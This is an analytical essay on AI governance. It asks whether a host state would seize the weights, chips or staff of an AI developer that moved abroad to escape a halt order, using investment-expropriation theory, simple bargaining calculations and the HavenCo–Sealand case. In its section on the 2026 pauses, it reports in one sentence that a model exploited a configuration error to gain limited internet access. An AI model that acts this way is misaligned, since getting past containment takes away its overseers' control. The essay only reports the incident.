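# Host-state capture of weights and staff from a sheltered AI project

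## What a sheltered AI project puts in its host's hands

A sheltered AI project is an AI developer that has moved abroad to escape an order from its home state to stop its work. The state that takes it in is the host state. The move can let the developer continue its research and give the host an industry that it had little chance of building alone. But the developer now depends on a government that controls the land under its data centre, the power lines, the police, the courts and the airport. If that government takes the project's assets, compels access to its model or prevents its staff from leaving, it has captured the project.

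Suppose a government orders its leading AI company to stop training models above a certain size. The directors think the order is a mistake, so they accept a foreign government's offer of a site, cheap electricity and a written promise not to interfere. Over some months the company ships out what it can and rebuilds the rest. Two years later, a new minister in the host country asks for a copy of the model. The company can refuse, but it has little recourse if the minister insists, because its home state regards it as a fugitive, the host's ministries issue its licences, and it cannot move its data centre.

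The scenario is hypothetical, since public reporting up to early December 2026 shows no frontier developer (a company training models at or near the most capable anywhere) leaving a country to escape a halt. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats departure as something that might happen over the next few years, and adds that companies have already tried to ward off regulation by threatening to relocate. Evidence about how a host would behave has to come from similar cases, each of which fits only in part. Foreign investors have a long history of disputes with host states, but a copper mine can't be copied the way model weights can. Data havens, jurisdictions that store data beyond the reach of other states' laws, mostly hold files and seldom host research teams. The state actions against AI firms in 2026 came from the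 firms' own governments, not from a foreign host.

### Halt orders and the pauses of 2026

A halt order is a binding government instruction to stop training or running certain AI systems. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes three activities that authorities might restrict: training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further training that changes how a finished model behaves). A company considering moving abroad to escape an order would care a great deal which of these the order covered, because a ban on running its best model would take away its business, while a ban on new training would leave it with its existing products and revenue.

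The subject became topical in 2026 because the AI industry itself began to talk about slowing down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had resumed training by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI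 Development* (2026).

Those pauses were voluntary, and a company has no reason to flee a pause it chose. The companies neither simply support nor simply oppose binding orders. In his November essay, Amodei wanted the law to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, but he called a general stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, 2026). Florida's attorney general did not wait for a new statute and asked a court in late September to bar OpenAI from releasing new models in the state until it met a list of conditions (TheBlaze, *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'*, 2026). President Trump, by contrast, wrote that the only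 guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (quoted in TechRadar, *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'*).

So by late 2026, some of the firms most likely to receive a halt order were asking for a limited version of one. They would probably be unlikely to flee, at least from a rule close to the one they proposed. A developer that thought the threshold absurd, or whose investors did, would be more likely to.

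The US government came closest to a halt order on 12 June 2026. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter received at 5:21 that afternoon suspended access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the directive was the first known US use of export control powers against a particular frontier model. The company stayed and negotiated, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic pledged to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions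 on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

The episode is weak evidence about what a company would do under a real halt. The directive, as Anthropic described it, concerned access to two models and did not require the company to stop training. It lasted eighteen days, while the company was preparing to go public. A ban with no end date would give its directors a much harder choice.

### Weights, chips and staff

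Redwood Research argues that a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property to put itself fully out of reach of US law. Such a company soon spends much of its money on chips and buildings, and its most valuable intellectual property is the model. That leaves chips, employees and the model as the three assets a host might want, and what the host could do with each differs greatly.

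Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models (those that anyone may download) at around one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a pocket notebook. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors AI runs on, but a cluster of only a few can run the trained model, so a host that obtains the weights can use the model without paying to train it.

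Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so the project may notice nothing and keep working for months after the host has taken what it wanted. Nobody can reliably reverse the theft. Barnett considers checking that every copy of a model is gone an unsolved problem, because ordinary training spreads copies and saved checkpoints over many chips. He is writing about governments that want proof of deletion from one another, but a project would face the same problem if its host promised to delete a copy. The host, in turn, could never be sure that a team in its territory had not left a copy with friends abroad.

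According to WPXI, Amodei estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A host that had the weights but nobody able to improve them would therefore own a leading model only briefly, though that model might still be very useful afterward.

Chips stay where the project installs them, along with the building, the cooling and the power supply. Redwood Research points out that smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would have to move millions. Its point is about companies trying to leave the United States secretly, but a sheltered project trying to leave its host secretly would face the same difficulty, even at a tenth of that size. A host that seizes the chips also deprives the project of their computing capacity, whereas copying the weights leaves the project with its own copy. Chips wear out and newer ones outperform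 them, so a seized data centre loses value every year unless somebody sells the host replacements.

Staff, unlike weights and chips, can refuse to cooperate. Researchers carry methods and judgement that no file records in full, and they can resign, work slowly or work badly in ways that a minister would struggle to detect. Few of them can be replaced. Barnett describes the population of researchers able to advance the frontier as relatively small. But Redwood Research doubts that staff expertise would be enough to compete with American companies without the model and the chips. A host therefore needs all three assets if it wants the project to keep improving, but only the weights and a modest number of chips to run the current model.

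### How the bargain changes after the move

Before the project commits to a host country, it can compare offers from several countries and turn down a host that demands too much. After it commits, much of what it has spent is a sunk investment, meaning money or equipment that it cannot recover or move. This exposes it to hold-up, in which one party demands better terms after the other has made a sunk investment.

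Suppose a project spends $10 billion on a data centre that will earn $3 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. The host promises a tax of 10 percent, so the project expects to keep $13.5 billion and decides to come. If the host had announced a tax of 50 percent, the project would have expected to keep only $7.5 billion, less than the data centre cost, and would have gone elsewhere. The day after the data centre opens, the host raises the tax to 50 percent. The project can leave and sell the chips for perhaps $3 billion, or stay and keep $7.5 billion. It stays, and would do so at any tax below 80 percent, where the two options are equal. The host loses nothing in this example by breaking its promise, but in practice it might lose a good deal, for instance if other investors are scared off.

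The sums in frontier AI are large enough to make this serious. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. The company would have to pay more than $400 billion whatever happens. A sheltered project would surely begin with far less, but it would face the same asymmetry without a friendly government to complain to.

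### From taxes to capture

A host would probably start with something milder than seizure. It could raise taxes or electricity prices, ask for a state shareholding, or demand priority use of the model for its army and ministries. Governments already make similar requests of AI and chip companies at home. Redwood Research notes that the US government bought a 10 percent share in the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI, at the government's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. TechRadar reported that the White House tried and failed to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to let its models be used for military and mass surveillance purposes. Each company kept its assets and staff, so none of these cases was capture, but they show that a state with strong laws and a free press will still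 pressure AI firms when it wants something from them.

The host's demands become capture when the project can no longer refuse them or leave. Capture takes three forms. Expropriation, a state's taking of private property with or without compensation, suits the chips, buildings and company shares. Compelled access suits the weights. The host may order the project to hand over a copy or to run the model on the host's behalf, while the company remains private and nominally independent. The third form is holding the staff, most simply through an exit ban, a state's order that a named person may not leave its territory.

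A host can combine these or use one alone. It might take the lead researchers' passports and leave every chip in private hands. It could also copy the method of the June directive, which was based on nationality. Most of a sheltered team would be foreigners in the host country, so a rule against foreign access could lock the researchers out of the model they had built.

### Three views of the danger

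There are three broad views on how likely capture is. The most pessimistic is that a host will turn on the project once the investment has been made, as Raymond Vernon's theory of the "obsolescing bargain" would predict for any foreign investor whose costs are sunk. The second is that a host will keep its word for as long as it needs what only a willing project can supply, above all the next model and the people who can train it. The third, which Redwood Research's essay supports, is that a host may never receive much worth capturing, because the home state can use export controls and financial sanctions to stop the project from leaving, or to cut it off from new chips and banks if it does leave.

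## The case that a host will turn on the project it shelters

The pessimistic view comes from the history of mining and oil. A foreign company arrives in a country that has a deposit. The government does not know how much ore there is, has few engineers and cannot raise the money to mine it, so it offers low taxes and a long concession. Ten years after the company starts digging, the mine makes a profit, local staff have learned much of the work, and the company cannot move the mine to another country. Voters ask why foreigners keep most of the money, and the government rewrites the terms.

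Raymond Vernon called this the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay*, his 1971 book on the spread of American companies abroad. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) traces the idea to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who suggested in 1969 that a host's bargaining strength might tend to grow over time. Vernon added the mechanism, in which the host holds the company's sunk investment to ransom.

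A host can turn on a project even if its original promises were honest. A low tax is fair for a venture that may find nothing, but it looks like a giveaway once the venture has succeeded. The host doesn't have to be poor or lawless either. Thomas and Worrall mention that the United Kingdom changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982, after the oil companies had built their platforms.

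Economists disagree about how far the pattern extends beyond mines and wells. Stephen Kobrin doubted in 1987 that it applied to manufacturing. Bennett and Sharpe's 1979 study of the Mexican car industry suggested that power there may even have shifted towards the foreign firms, because local businesses came to depend on them and lobbied for them. Thomas and Worrall concluded from their model that the pattern holds for factories, and that any opposing force would have to be especially strong to cancel it. Sauvant and Wells also object in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* (2021) that investment treaties now protect companies that do not want to renegotiate.

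Like a car maker, a sheltered project has to keep improving its product, but its data centre is as immobile as a mine. The car makers in Mexico were protected by local firms whose business depended on them, and a sheltered project starts without such firms. It could acquire them over time, though probably not in the first two or three years.

### The World Bank's version for data centres

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that year's edition of its World Development Report, applies Vernon's argument to AI. Data centres and chip plants tie large investments to one place. Once a company has built them, according to the World Bank, the government can raise the preferential tax rates it agreed to, renegotiate access to land or power, require companies to keep data inside the country and, in extreme cases, expropriate the assets.

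The same chapter describes the incentives that hosts offer at first. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity to attract AI and data centre investment. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign cloud and data centre operators that runs until 2047. Vernon's argument would lead us to expect generous terms like these at the start, but a later government could withdraw them, and India's tax holiday would have to last through several elections.

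According to the World Bank, companies fear sudden changes of rules rather than regulation itself, since they routinely invest in heavily regulated places. A project that has fled a halt order might therefore accept quite strict rules in the host country, provided it knew them before it built anything. A host that imposed its own halt two years later would do more damage than one that announced it at the outset.

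The World Bank's claim is a prediction by analogy. It relies on Vernon's book and a 1984 study by Kobrin, both much older than the AI industry. Its list includes the building and the data but not the model weights or the researchers. That list is arguably too short for a sheltered project, which brings assets that a government may want for reasons other than revenue. The World Bank also reports that many governments have begun to seek ownership or control of the physical resources behind AI, often under the name of AI sovereignty, to depend less on foreign suppliers. A host with that policy would have a motive to take over the project even if it were satisfied with the tax revenue.

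The World Bank notes that AI firms have considerable influence over governments because switching suppliers is costly, and that a firm's withdrawal is a credible possibility even if nobody threatens it. An ordinary cloud company can close one data centre out of fifty and carry on, but the sheltered project may have only one, and few other countries might be willing to defy its home state by hosting it.

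### The last round

Thomas and Worrall give the sharpest version of the pessimistic view. In their model, a company decides each period how much to invest, and a contract specifies how much of the output goes to the host government. Because the host is sovereign, it can break the contract and confiscate the whole output without legal penalty. The company can respond only by leaving and never investing again.

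If there is only one period, the host has no reason to hold back. Thomas and Worrall write that it would certainly expropriate, and that a company that knew this would not invest. Adding more periods does not help if everyone knows which one is last. Suppose the relationship will end in year ten. The host would take everything that year, so the company will not invest then. This means the host gains nothing by behaving well in year nine, because no investment will follow whatever it does, so it would take everything that year too. The company expects this and does not invest in year nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the company never invests.

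For this reason, Thomas and Worrall study a relationship without a final period. The company and the host can then reach a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps without a court because it gains more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. The host gives up a windfall today to keep receiving its share. In their model, the host is trustworthy because it expects the relationship to continue, so anything that shortens that future makes it less trustworthy.

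Some people in AI expect the future, in this sense, to be short. They anticipate an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve their own successors so quickly that many years of progress happen in a few months. A host that expected one soon might treat the months before it as the last round of its dealings with the project. This is an inference that Thomas and Worrall, who were writing about factories, did not make.

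A host has two reasons to treat the project well, and AI progress could weaken both. The first is that it needs the project's researchers to build the next model. If AI systems could do the research themselves, a government that held the weights and enough chips would no longer need the researchers. The second is that a government that breaks its word to one investor has to worry about losing the trust of others. It may worry much less if it believes it is about to own the most valuable technology in the world.

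Several things weaken the analogy. It depends on the host expecting an intelligence explosion, and a finance minister who considers one science fiction will still value future tax receipts. The backward reasoning from year ten also needs a date, and nobody knows when the explosion would happen. If it is expected to come from the project's own work, the host has a strong reason to leave the team alone until that work is nearly done, though this only postpones the danger until the project has the most to lose.

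The problem also remains when the end date is unknown. Suppose a host values a dollar next year at 90 cents today and believes there is a 45 percent chance each year that the arrangement will end. A dollar promised for next year is then worth 0.9 × 0.55, or about 50 cents, so the host will act like a far more impatient government than it is.

### When keeping the deal pays

A calculation with four quantities, simpler than Thomas and Worrall's model, shows how much a host would have to receive to gain more from keeping its agreement than from breaking it.

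- V is the project's yearly value to whoever controls it, including any military or administrative use.
- s is the host's share of that value under the deal, whether it arrives as tax, shares or free access to the model.
- φ is the surviving share, the fraction of the yearly value that the host still gets after capture.
- δ is the discount factor, which measures how much next year's value counts against this year's, from 0 to 1.

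If the host keeps the deal, it receives sV this year and every year after. Discounting each year by a further δ gives

sV + δsV + δ²sV + … = sV/(1−δ).

If the host captures the project, it takes the entire value this year and the surviving share in every later year:

V + δφV + δ²φV + … = V + δφV/(1−δ).

The host keeps its word only if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1−δ)/V gives the condition

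s ≥ 1 − δ(1−φ).

The right-hand side is the smallest share at which the host does better by honoring the deal than by capturing the project. It rises when the host is impatient (low δ) and when the project would survive capture well (high φ). The table shows it for a few values, all illustrative because there is no sheltered project to measure.

| Surviving share after capture (φ) | Smallest share for a patient host (δ = 0.9) | Smallest share for an impatient host (δ = 0.5) |
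|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 95% |

The data centre from the earlier example earned $3 billion a year, and the host had promised to tax those earnings at 10 percent. If the earnings continue indefinitely and δ is 0.9, the promised tax is worth $3 billion to the host in total. Capture is worth $3 billion in the first year, plus $13.5 billion for the later years if half the value survives. The host would need a 55 percent share of the earnings for the tax to be worth as much as capture.

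If the project would be worthless without its team, a patient host will accept a tenth share. Thomas and Worrall's basic model resembles this case, because the host can seize one period's output but then gets no more investment. A mine is the opposite case, because the ore remains after the company leaves. Much of the disagreement about capture is therefore about φ, which reflects how well the host could run the project without its team. Someone who thinks a government could run it nearly as well as its founders should expect betrayal under almost any deal the founders would accept.

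The founders also have a limit. In the earlier example, the data centre cost $10 billion and earned $15 billion over five years, so the project would lose money if it gave up more than a third of the earnings. Even at a one-third share, a host with δ at 0.9 could be trusted only if less than about 26 percent of the value survived capture. If more survived, no tax rate would be both low enough for the project and high enough to keep the host honest. The comparison is rough, since it assumes that the project can rebuild on the same terms every five years, but it shows how a deal that would benefit both sides might never happen.

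Some of the terms can move against the project after it arrives. Thomas and Worrall list Cuba in 1959–60 and Chile in 1971–72 among the places where expropriations followed a change of regime. A minister who expects to lose office next year has a low δ, whatever the country's long-term interest. The host can also raise φ by sending its own engineers to work alongside the team, which would look like friendly cooperation at the time.

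Success can also tempt the host to capture the project. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the temptation to confiscate is greatest when output is high, and the contract has to promise the host more in future to offset it. Suppose a breakthrough makes this year worth five ordinary years, with δ at 0.9 and φ at 0.5. Keeping the deal is then worth 14sV to the host and capture is worth 9.5V, so the smallest share that deters capture rises from 55 percent to 68 percent. The most dangerous breakthrough is one the host believes will not happen again. A lasting rise in value can give the host more reason to wait, as can investing in stages.

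### What a penalty adds

So far, the host's only loss from capture has been the project's cooperation. In practice, it might also face sanctions, a compensation award or the loss of other investors. If these impose a one-off cost P, the value of capture falls by P, and the smallest share that deters the host from capture falls by P(1−δ)/V.

For the patient host, a penalty equal to one year of the project's value lowers the required share by only 10 percentage points, because the host spreads the loss over many years of gains. If half the value survives capture, the penalty on the $3 billion project would have to be $13.5 billion for the 10 percent tax to deter capture. A penalty that large would matter to a government only if someone could collect it.

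The same penalty works better on an impatient government. With δ at 0.5, a penalty of one year's value lowers the required share by 50 points, from 75 percent to 25 percent when φ is 0.5. The penalty cancels the first year's gain, and an impatient government cares little about later years. This holds only if the penalty is immediate. An impatient government will barely consider an arbitration award that takes six years.

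The calculation has a serious gap because it assumes that the project would notice a breach. If a host seizes the building or closes the airport, it has plainly broken the deal, and the project can stop cooperating. A host that secretly copies the weights has the model and still receives its share of the project's value. It loses nothing unless somebody finds out, so none of the percentages in the table would deter it. For the weights alone, the pessimistic view holds without a theory of bargaining if the host wants a copy and thinks it can get one secretly.

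### HavenCo and Sealand

At least one technology company has moved to escape governments and then lost its business to its new host government. Grimmelmann (2012) reconstructed the case in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* from company documents, the founders' accounts and British archives.

Sealand is a concrete and steel platform that Britain built in the North Sea, seven miles off its coast, for anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality with himself as ruler. In 1998, two programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met at a cryptography conference on the Caribbean island of Anguilla. They distrusted government power and wanted to set up a data haven. Hastings had already tried Anguilla, where he found corruption, bans on gambling and pornography, and courts that could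 shut a company down.

Sealand seemed better because it claimed to be a state and its ruler was willing to leave the internet alone. The founders launched their company, HavenCo, in 2000 with a cover story in *Wired*. Their plan gave them two-thirds of the shares and split the rest between advisers and the Bates family. HavenCo also agreed to pay Sealand large cash sums on a set schedule, because it expected large profits within a few years. One projection put revenue as high as $65 million by the end of the third year.

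In their business plan, the founders named breach of contract as the only danger from their hosts, the Bates family, and called it unlikely, because "once we will have taken occupation of his island, we will control Sealand." They expected bargaining power to move towards them after the investment, the reverse of what Vernon would have predicted.

The money did not arrive. HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. The company that supplied its cable link to England went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage, and the replacement satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. Hastings left in the summer of 2000. Lackey later said HavenCo had only been breaking even on its cash costs, with the payments to Sealand still to come.

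Until the autumn of 2001, an informal understanding with Roy's son Michael, the prince regent, kept those payments from becoming urgent. According to Lackey, an adviser to the family then began interfering in technical decisions and worried that HavenCo was bad for Sealand's image and its hopes of recognition as a state. In May 2002, a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed streaming films from Sealand without the studios' permission. The family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against the platform. Lackey decided to leave gradually. By then he had begun adding services without telling the family, and Michael had lost trust in him.

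In November 2002, Sealand offered to take over HavenCo. Under the agreement, Sealand would restructure the company's debts and start paying them, issue shares and continue the business, while Lackey would sell its services as a reseller. Lackey handed over administrative access to the servers. By his account, given at the Defcon hacker conference in 2003, the Bates family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept personal computers he had left behind and never paid the $220,000 the company owed him. He called HavenCo "effectively 'nationalized'". Michael Bates disputes this account and says that he too put a lot of time and effort into HavenCo and received almost nothing.

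The two versions differ on who wronged whom, but they agree that the host gained control. It did so by contract, without a raid. HavenCo had planned to switch off its machines, and destroy them if necessary, if outsiders attacked the platform. That plan did not help when the founder who ran the servers gave up the passwords in return for a promise. A sheltered project that guards its weights against theft could lose them in the same way, by signing a rescue package because it is short of money.

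The outcome also fits the calculation above, although HavenCo was worth little. A host compares what it would gain from capture with what it already receives, and HavenCo was not meeting its obligations to Sealand. When a host receives nothing, a takeover is worthwhile even if little of the project's value survives. HavenCo kept little value after the takeover. It adopted much more restrictive terms of service, its website went offline in 2008, and the company eventually disappeared.

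HavenCo had no practical remedy. It could have complained to a tribunal on Sealand, but Sealand's ruler had the final decision. It could also have sued in another country, but a foreign court that ruled against Sealand would have been treating it as less than a sovereign state, and sovereignty was HavenCo's entire selling point. Lackey gave this as a reason for not suing. An AI project would face a milder version of this problem, because a recognised host remains a state even if it loses a lawsuit. But the project would still be asking for help from the legal system of the country it had left, or from other countries that did not want to offend either government.

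Sealand, a platform with a single-digit population, is an extreme case of a host with little to restrain it, which limits how far its example applies to real states. It had no independent judges, press or political parties, and Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo failed from too little law rather than too much. A country with established courts and a parliament would find it harder to do what the Bates family allegedly did. It would also have more to lose, since other businesses would be watching, whereas Sealand had hardly any others to frighten away.

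But Grimmelmann also points out that HavenCo's hostility to national authority led it to Sealand, and an AI project could end up with a similar host for similar reasons. If its home state and most other law-bound countries had agreed on a halt, the willing hosts might disproportionately be governments that accept few limits on themselves. If the halt were one country's unusual policy, the project could choose among ordinary democracies, and the comparison with Sealand would be much weaker.

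The Sealand case probably understates a host's ability to exploit a project it captures. The family that ran Sealand had no engineers, no army and no use for the servers beyond the rent. A real state could staff and guard a data centre and use the model in its ministries, so a captured project would keep more of its value. The case offers no evidence about how a host treats a thriving project, because the company Sealand took over had about ten customers and was already behind on its payments.

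## The case that a host keeps its word while it needs the project

Sealand gave up very little by taking over HavenCo. A host could lose much more by seizing a successful AI project. Suppose the host's ministries, banks and army all use the project's model, the project replaces that model with a better one every year, and nobody else in the country could build the replacement. By seizing the project, the host would get this year's model but lose next year's. Even a government with no scruples and no court to fear might therefore leave the project alone.

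This view doesn't require honest ministers, only ministers who know that the project would be worth much less after capture.

### What a seizure leaves behind

Eaton and Gersovitz (1982) argue in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility* that a company may build a plant in a country whose government can seize it, because the government cannot also seize the people who know how to run it. In their model, an economy produces goods with labour, capital (plant, equipment and stocks) and management (technical knowledge, organisation and access to overseas markets). Once foreigners have built the plant, the government compares the country's income with and without seizing it. If it leaves the plant alone, the country earns wages and taxes. If it seizes the plant, the country keeps everything the plant produces but has to run it with its own managers, because the foreign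 managers go home and no other foreigners replace them.

Foreign companies foresee this comparison, so they stop investing at the point where the government would start to gain from seizure. If everyone predicts correctly, no government ever expropriates anything, but a country may get less investment than it would if its government could make a binding promise not to seize it. The rarity of seizures is therefore weak evidence that hosts are harmless, since companies may have kept their investments too small to be worth taking.

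The more managers a host has of its own, the more attractive seizure becomes and the less foreigners invest. A host that already had all the managers it could use would seize any foreign plant, so nobody would build one. Engineers whom the host sends to work alongside a sheltered team would add to its supply of managers.

Tomz and Wright (2008), in *Sovereign Theft*, restate the argument by asking which of the investor's contributions the host can keep. A trained local workforce can run a plant long after the investor has gone. Other contributions have to be supplied continually, such as parts from another branch of the company or the judgement of its foreign managers. Where a plant depends on these, seizure destroys much of its value, especially if the investor stops supplying them in retaliation and nobody else sells the same thing.

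An AI project makes both kinds of contribution, since the host can keep the weights but needs the researchers again for each new model. The condition in the previous section assumed that a captured project keeps the same share of its value (φ) in every later year, which fits a mine better than an AI project. If a captured project instead lost half its remaining value every year as competitors overtook it, a patient host (with a discount factor, δ, of 0.9) would gain by honouring any deal that paid it at least 18 percent of the yearly value. With half the value surviving permanently, the threshold was 55 percent. The figures for the host's choice in this section are illustrative.

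The argument works only if the foreigners would leave after a seizure, as Eaton and Gersovitz admit. If investors had no reputation to protect, they would have no reason to withhold their skills, and governments would always seize. After seizing an AI project, the host could double the researchers' salaries, and some would stay for the money, particularly if their home state wanted to prosecute them. But Tomz and Wright point out that scarce skills make the threat of withdrawal more credible, because competitors can't step in and undercut it. Frontier researchers are scarce, so a host that drove away most of the team would struggle to hire another.

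Christensen (2010), in *Democracy and Expropriations*, gives two reasons why mines are easy to seize, besides the sunk costs and the immovable ore. Most developing countries can learn to run an operating mine, and the product sells for about the same price whoever owns it. A host could learn to run an existing model about as easily as a mine, but training the next one is much harder. Access to a seized model would also sell for less, since foreign customers who would buy seized copper might not send their data to a seized model. A host that wanted export income would therefore lose most of it, but would lose much less if it wanted the model for its own army.

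### What happened to factories

Governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up their holdings between 1960 and 1976, according to figures that Thomas and Worrall cite. Those firms made up only 4.4 percent of the value of foreign-owned firms in the same countries. By another estimate, the share seized without compensation in 1956–72 was nearly 20 percent, most of it in Cuba. There were no major expropriations after 1978, as of Thomas and Worrall's writing in 1990. Most foreign investors kept their property even in the years of major expropriations, though companies that expected to lose theirs had presumably stayed away.

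Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, provides the best test of whether bargaining power in manufacturing shifts to the host over time. He studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and used the parent company's ownership share to measure who had won the bargain. Relative bargaining power explained the results, as Vernon would have expected, but Kobrin did not find the steady shift towards the host that researchers had found in mining and oil. Power could move to the host where the technology was mature and the factory had few links to the rest of the company. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production across many countries, power shifted to the host very slowly, and the companies' power might even grow. Fagre and Wells (1982), in *Bargaining Power of Multinationals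 and Host Governments*, had similarly reported that foreign ownership appeared to depend on the company's level of technology and on how much the subsidiary exported to other parts of the firm.

A sheltered project meets only one of Kobrin's two conditions. Its technology changes faster than almost any factory's, but it may have a single site and no foreign branches that the host needs. Kobrin's sample may also make companies look more secure than they were. He removed eleven firms that told him they no longer manufactured in developing countries, which would have excluded any firm that had lost its only subsidiary there to a government. Ownership share is also a poor measure of the risk that a host copies the weights, because the company could keep 100 percent of its shares and still lose its most valuable asset.

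The Mexican car industry shows the mechanism in more detail. In *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power*, Bennett and Sharpe (1979) studied the 1960–64 negotiations over Mexico's plan to replace imported cars and assembly kits with domestic manufacture. The government hoped for a handful of tightly regulated firms, but it approved ten of the eighteen that applied, far more than the market warranted. It won a rule requiring each firm to make at least 60 percent of every vehicle in Mexico, but dropped its demand that Mexicans own a majority of the car makers.

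Bennett and Sharpe argue that the state had the most power at this point, because the firms wanted access to Mexican buyers and did not yet have it. Once the firms were in the market, their ties to local businesses protected them. Bennett and Sharpe also conclude that nationalization was not a credible threat as long as the industry depended on foreign technology.

This only partly carries over to a sheltered project. The car makers won at the entry stage largely because their home governments helped them, whereas a sheltered project's home government would be lobbying against it. The American ambassador told the Mexican minister that Washington would look unfavourably on the exclusion of American firms. Japan threatened to buy less cotton, Mexico's biggest source of foreign exchange, unless Mexico approved Nissan.

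The point about technology applies better to AI, though a host's need for it depends on what its own people will accept. Bennett and Sharpe think Mexico could probably have designed a functional car itself, and a state-owned firm had already started work on its own truck, which later succeeded. But the Mexican middle class wanted modern, American-style cars, and only the foreign firms could make those. A host could likewise run a free open model on its own chips. That might satisfy its tax office, but probably not an army whose rivals had a better model.

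Mexico never seized the car makers, but it kept changing their terms. Bennett and Sharpe's *Transnational Corporations, Export-Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade* describes how the government began requiring firms to balance their imports of parts with exports in 1969, then sharply raised the required exports in 1977. The government could not always make firms comply. Bennett and Sharpe's *Transnational Corporations And The Political Economy Of Export Promotion* (1979) lists the difficulty of punishing uncooperative firms among the policy's problems.

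Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, propose a theory that fits this pattern better than Vernon's. They report that scholars of international business widely believed his theory had outlived its usefulness, since companies had mostly kept their power and governments had moved from obstructing foreign investors to courting them. Their model keeps Vernon's idea that the outcome depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but drops his assumption that a single deal is struck at entry and must then decay. Instead, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many separate policies, and their goals may overlap. Vernon's pattern becomes a special case of this model.

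On this account, a sheltered project would negotiate with its host more or less permanently, over matters such as visas and electricity prices. That seems realistic, but it offers little reassurance, because the theory allows the bargain to move in either direction and the project can't use it to predict which way its own will go. Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula (2023), in *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining*, also criticize researchers for concentrating on differences between companies and paying far less attention to differences between host governments, which a project choosing a host would want to know about.

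### How companies keep themselves needed

Companies that invest abroad take steps to stay useful to their hosts. Thomas and Worrall mention several, and a sheltered project could copy most of them at some cost.

The simplest strategy is to keep innovating, so that the host is always waiting for something it has not yet received. Frontier AI developers do this anyway. It is also the only one of these strategies that helps against a host that copies the weights in secret, because the copied weights become outdated. But the project has to stay ahead of everyone else, including the free open models, with whatever money and chips it brought. If it falls a year behind, the host can download an open model to replace it.

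Companies also commit their money in stages. Theodore Moran found that chemical companies departed from "engineering and economic optimality" to have something new to offer when the authorities pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy policy, and later resumed it in six stages. A sheltered project could buy its chips in yearly batches, each conditional on the host's conduct. This would slow the project, and when the leading developers are only a few months apart, a half-built data centre could make it fall behind them.

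A third approach is to split the work between countries, with the researchers in one and the chips in another, so neither government could seize a working project. But the weights have to be where the chips are, and any copy kept with the researchers gives a second government something to take. The project would also need two countries willing to defy its home government.

Some companies choose technology that outsiders can't easily operate. Eaton and Gersovitz show that an investor may accept a more expensive production method if it makes the plant less useful to a government that seizes it. When many investors compete to enter, the host also gains, because they can safely invest more. An investor without competitors uses the same method to pay the host less. Christensen describes a related model by Monika Schnitzer, in which the investor protects its plant by keeping control of one essential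 input.

Relying on the host's need for the project works badly for a finished AI model, which runs on standard chips. It could work better for training, where the project might use software that only its own engineers understand. But new staff would struggle with that software too, and a host with any interest in safety would ask for documentation.

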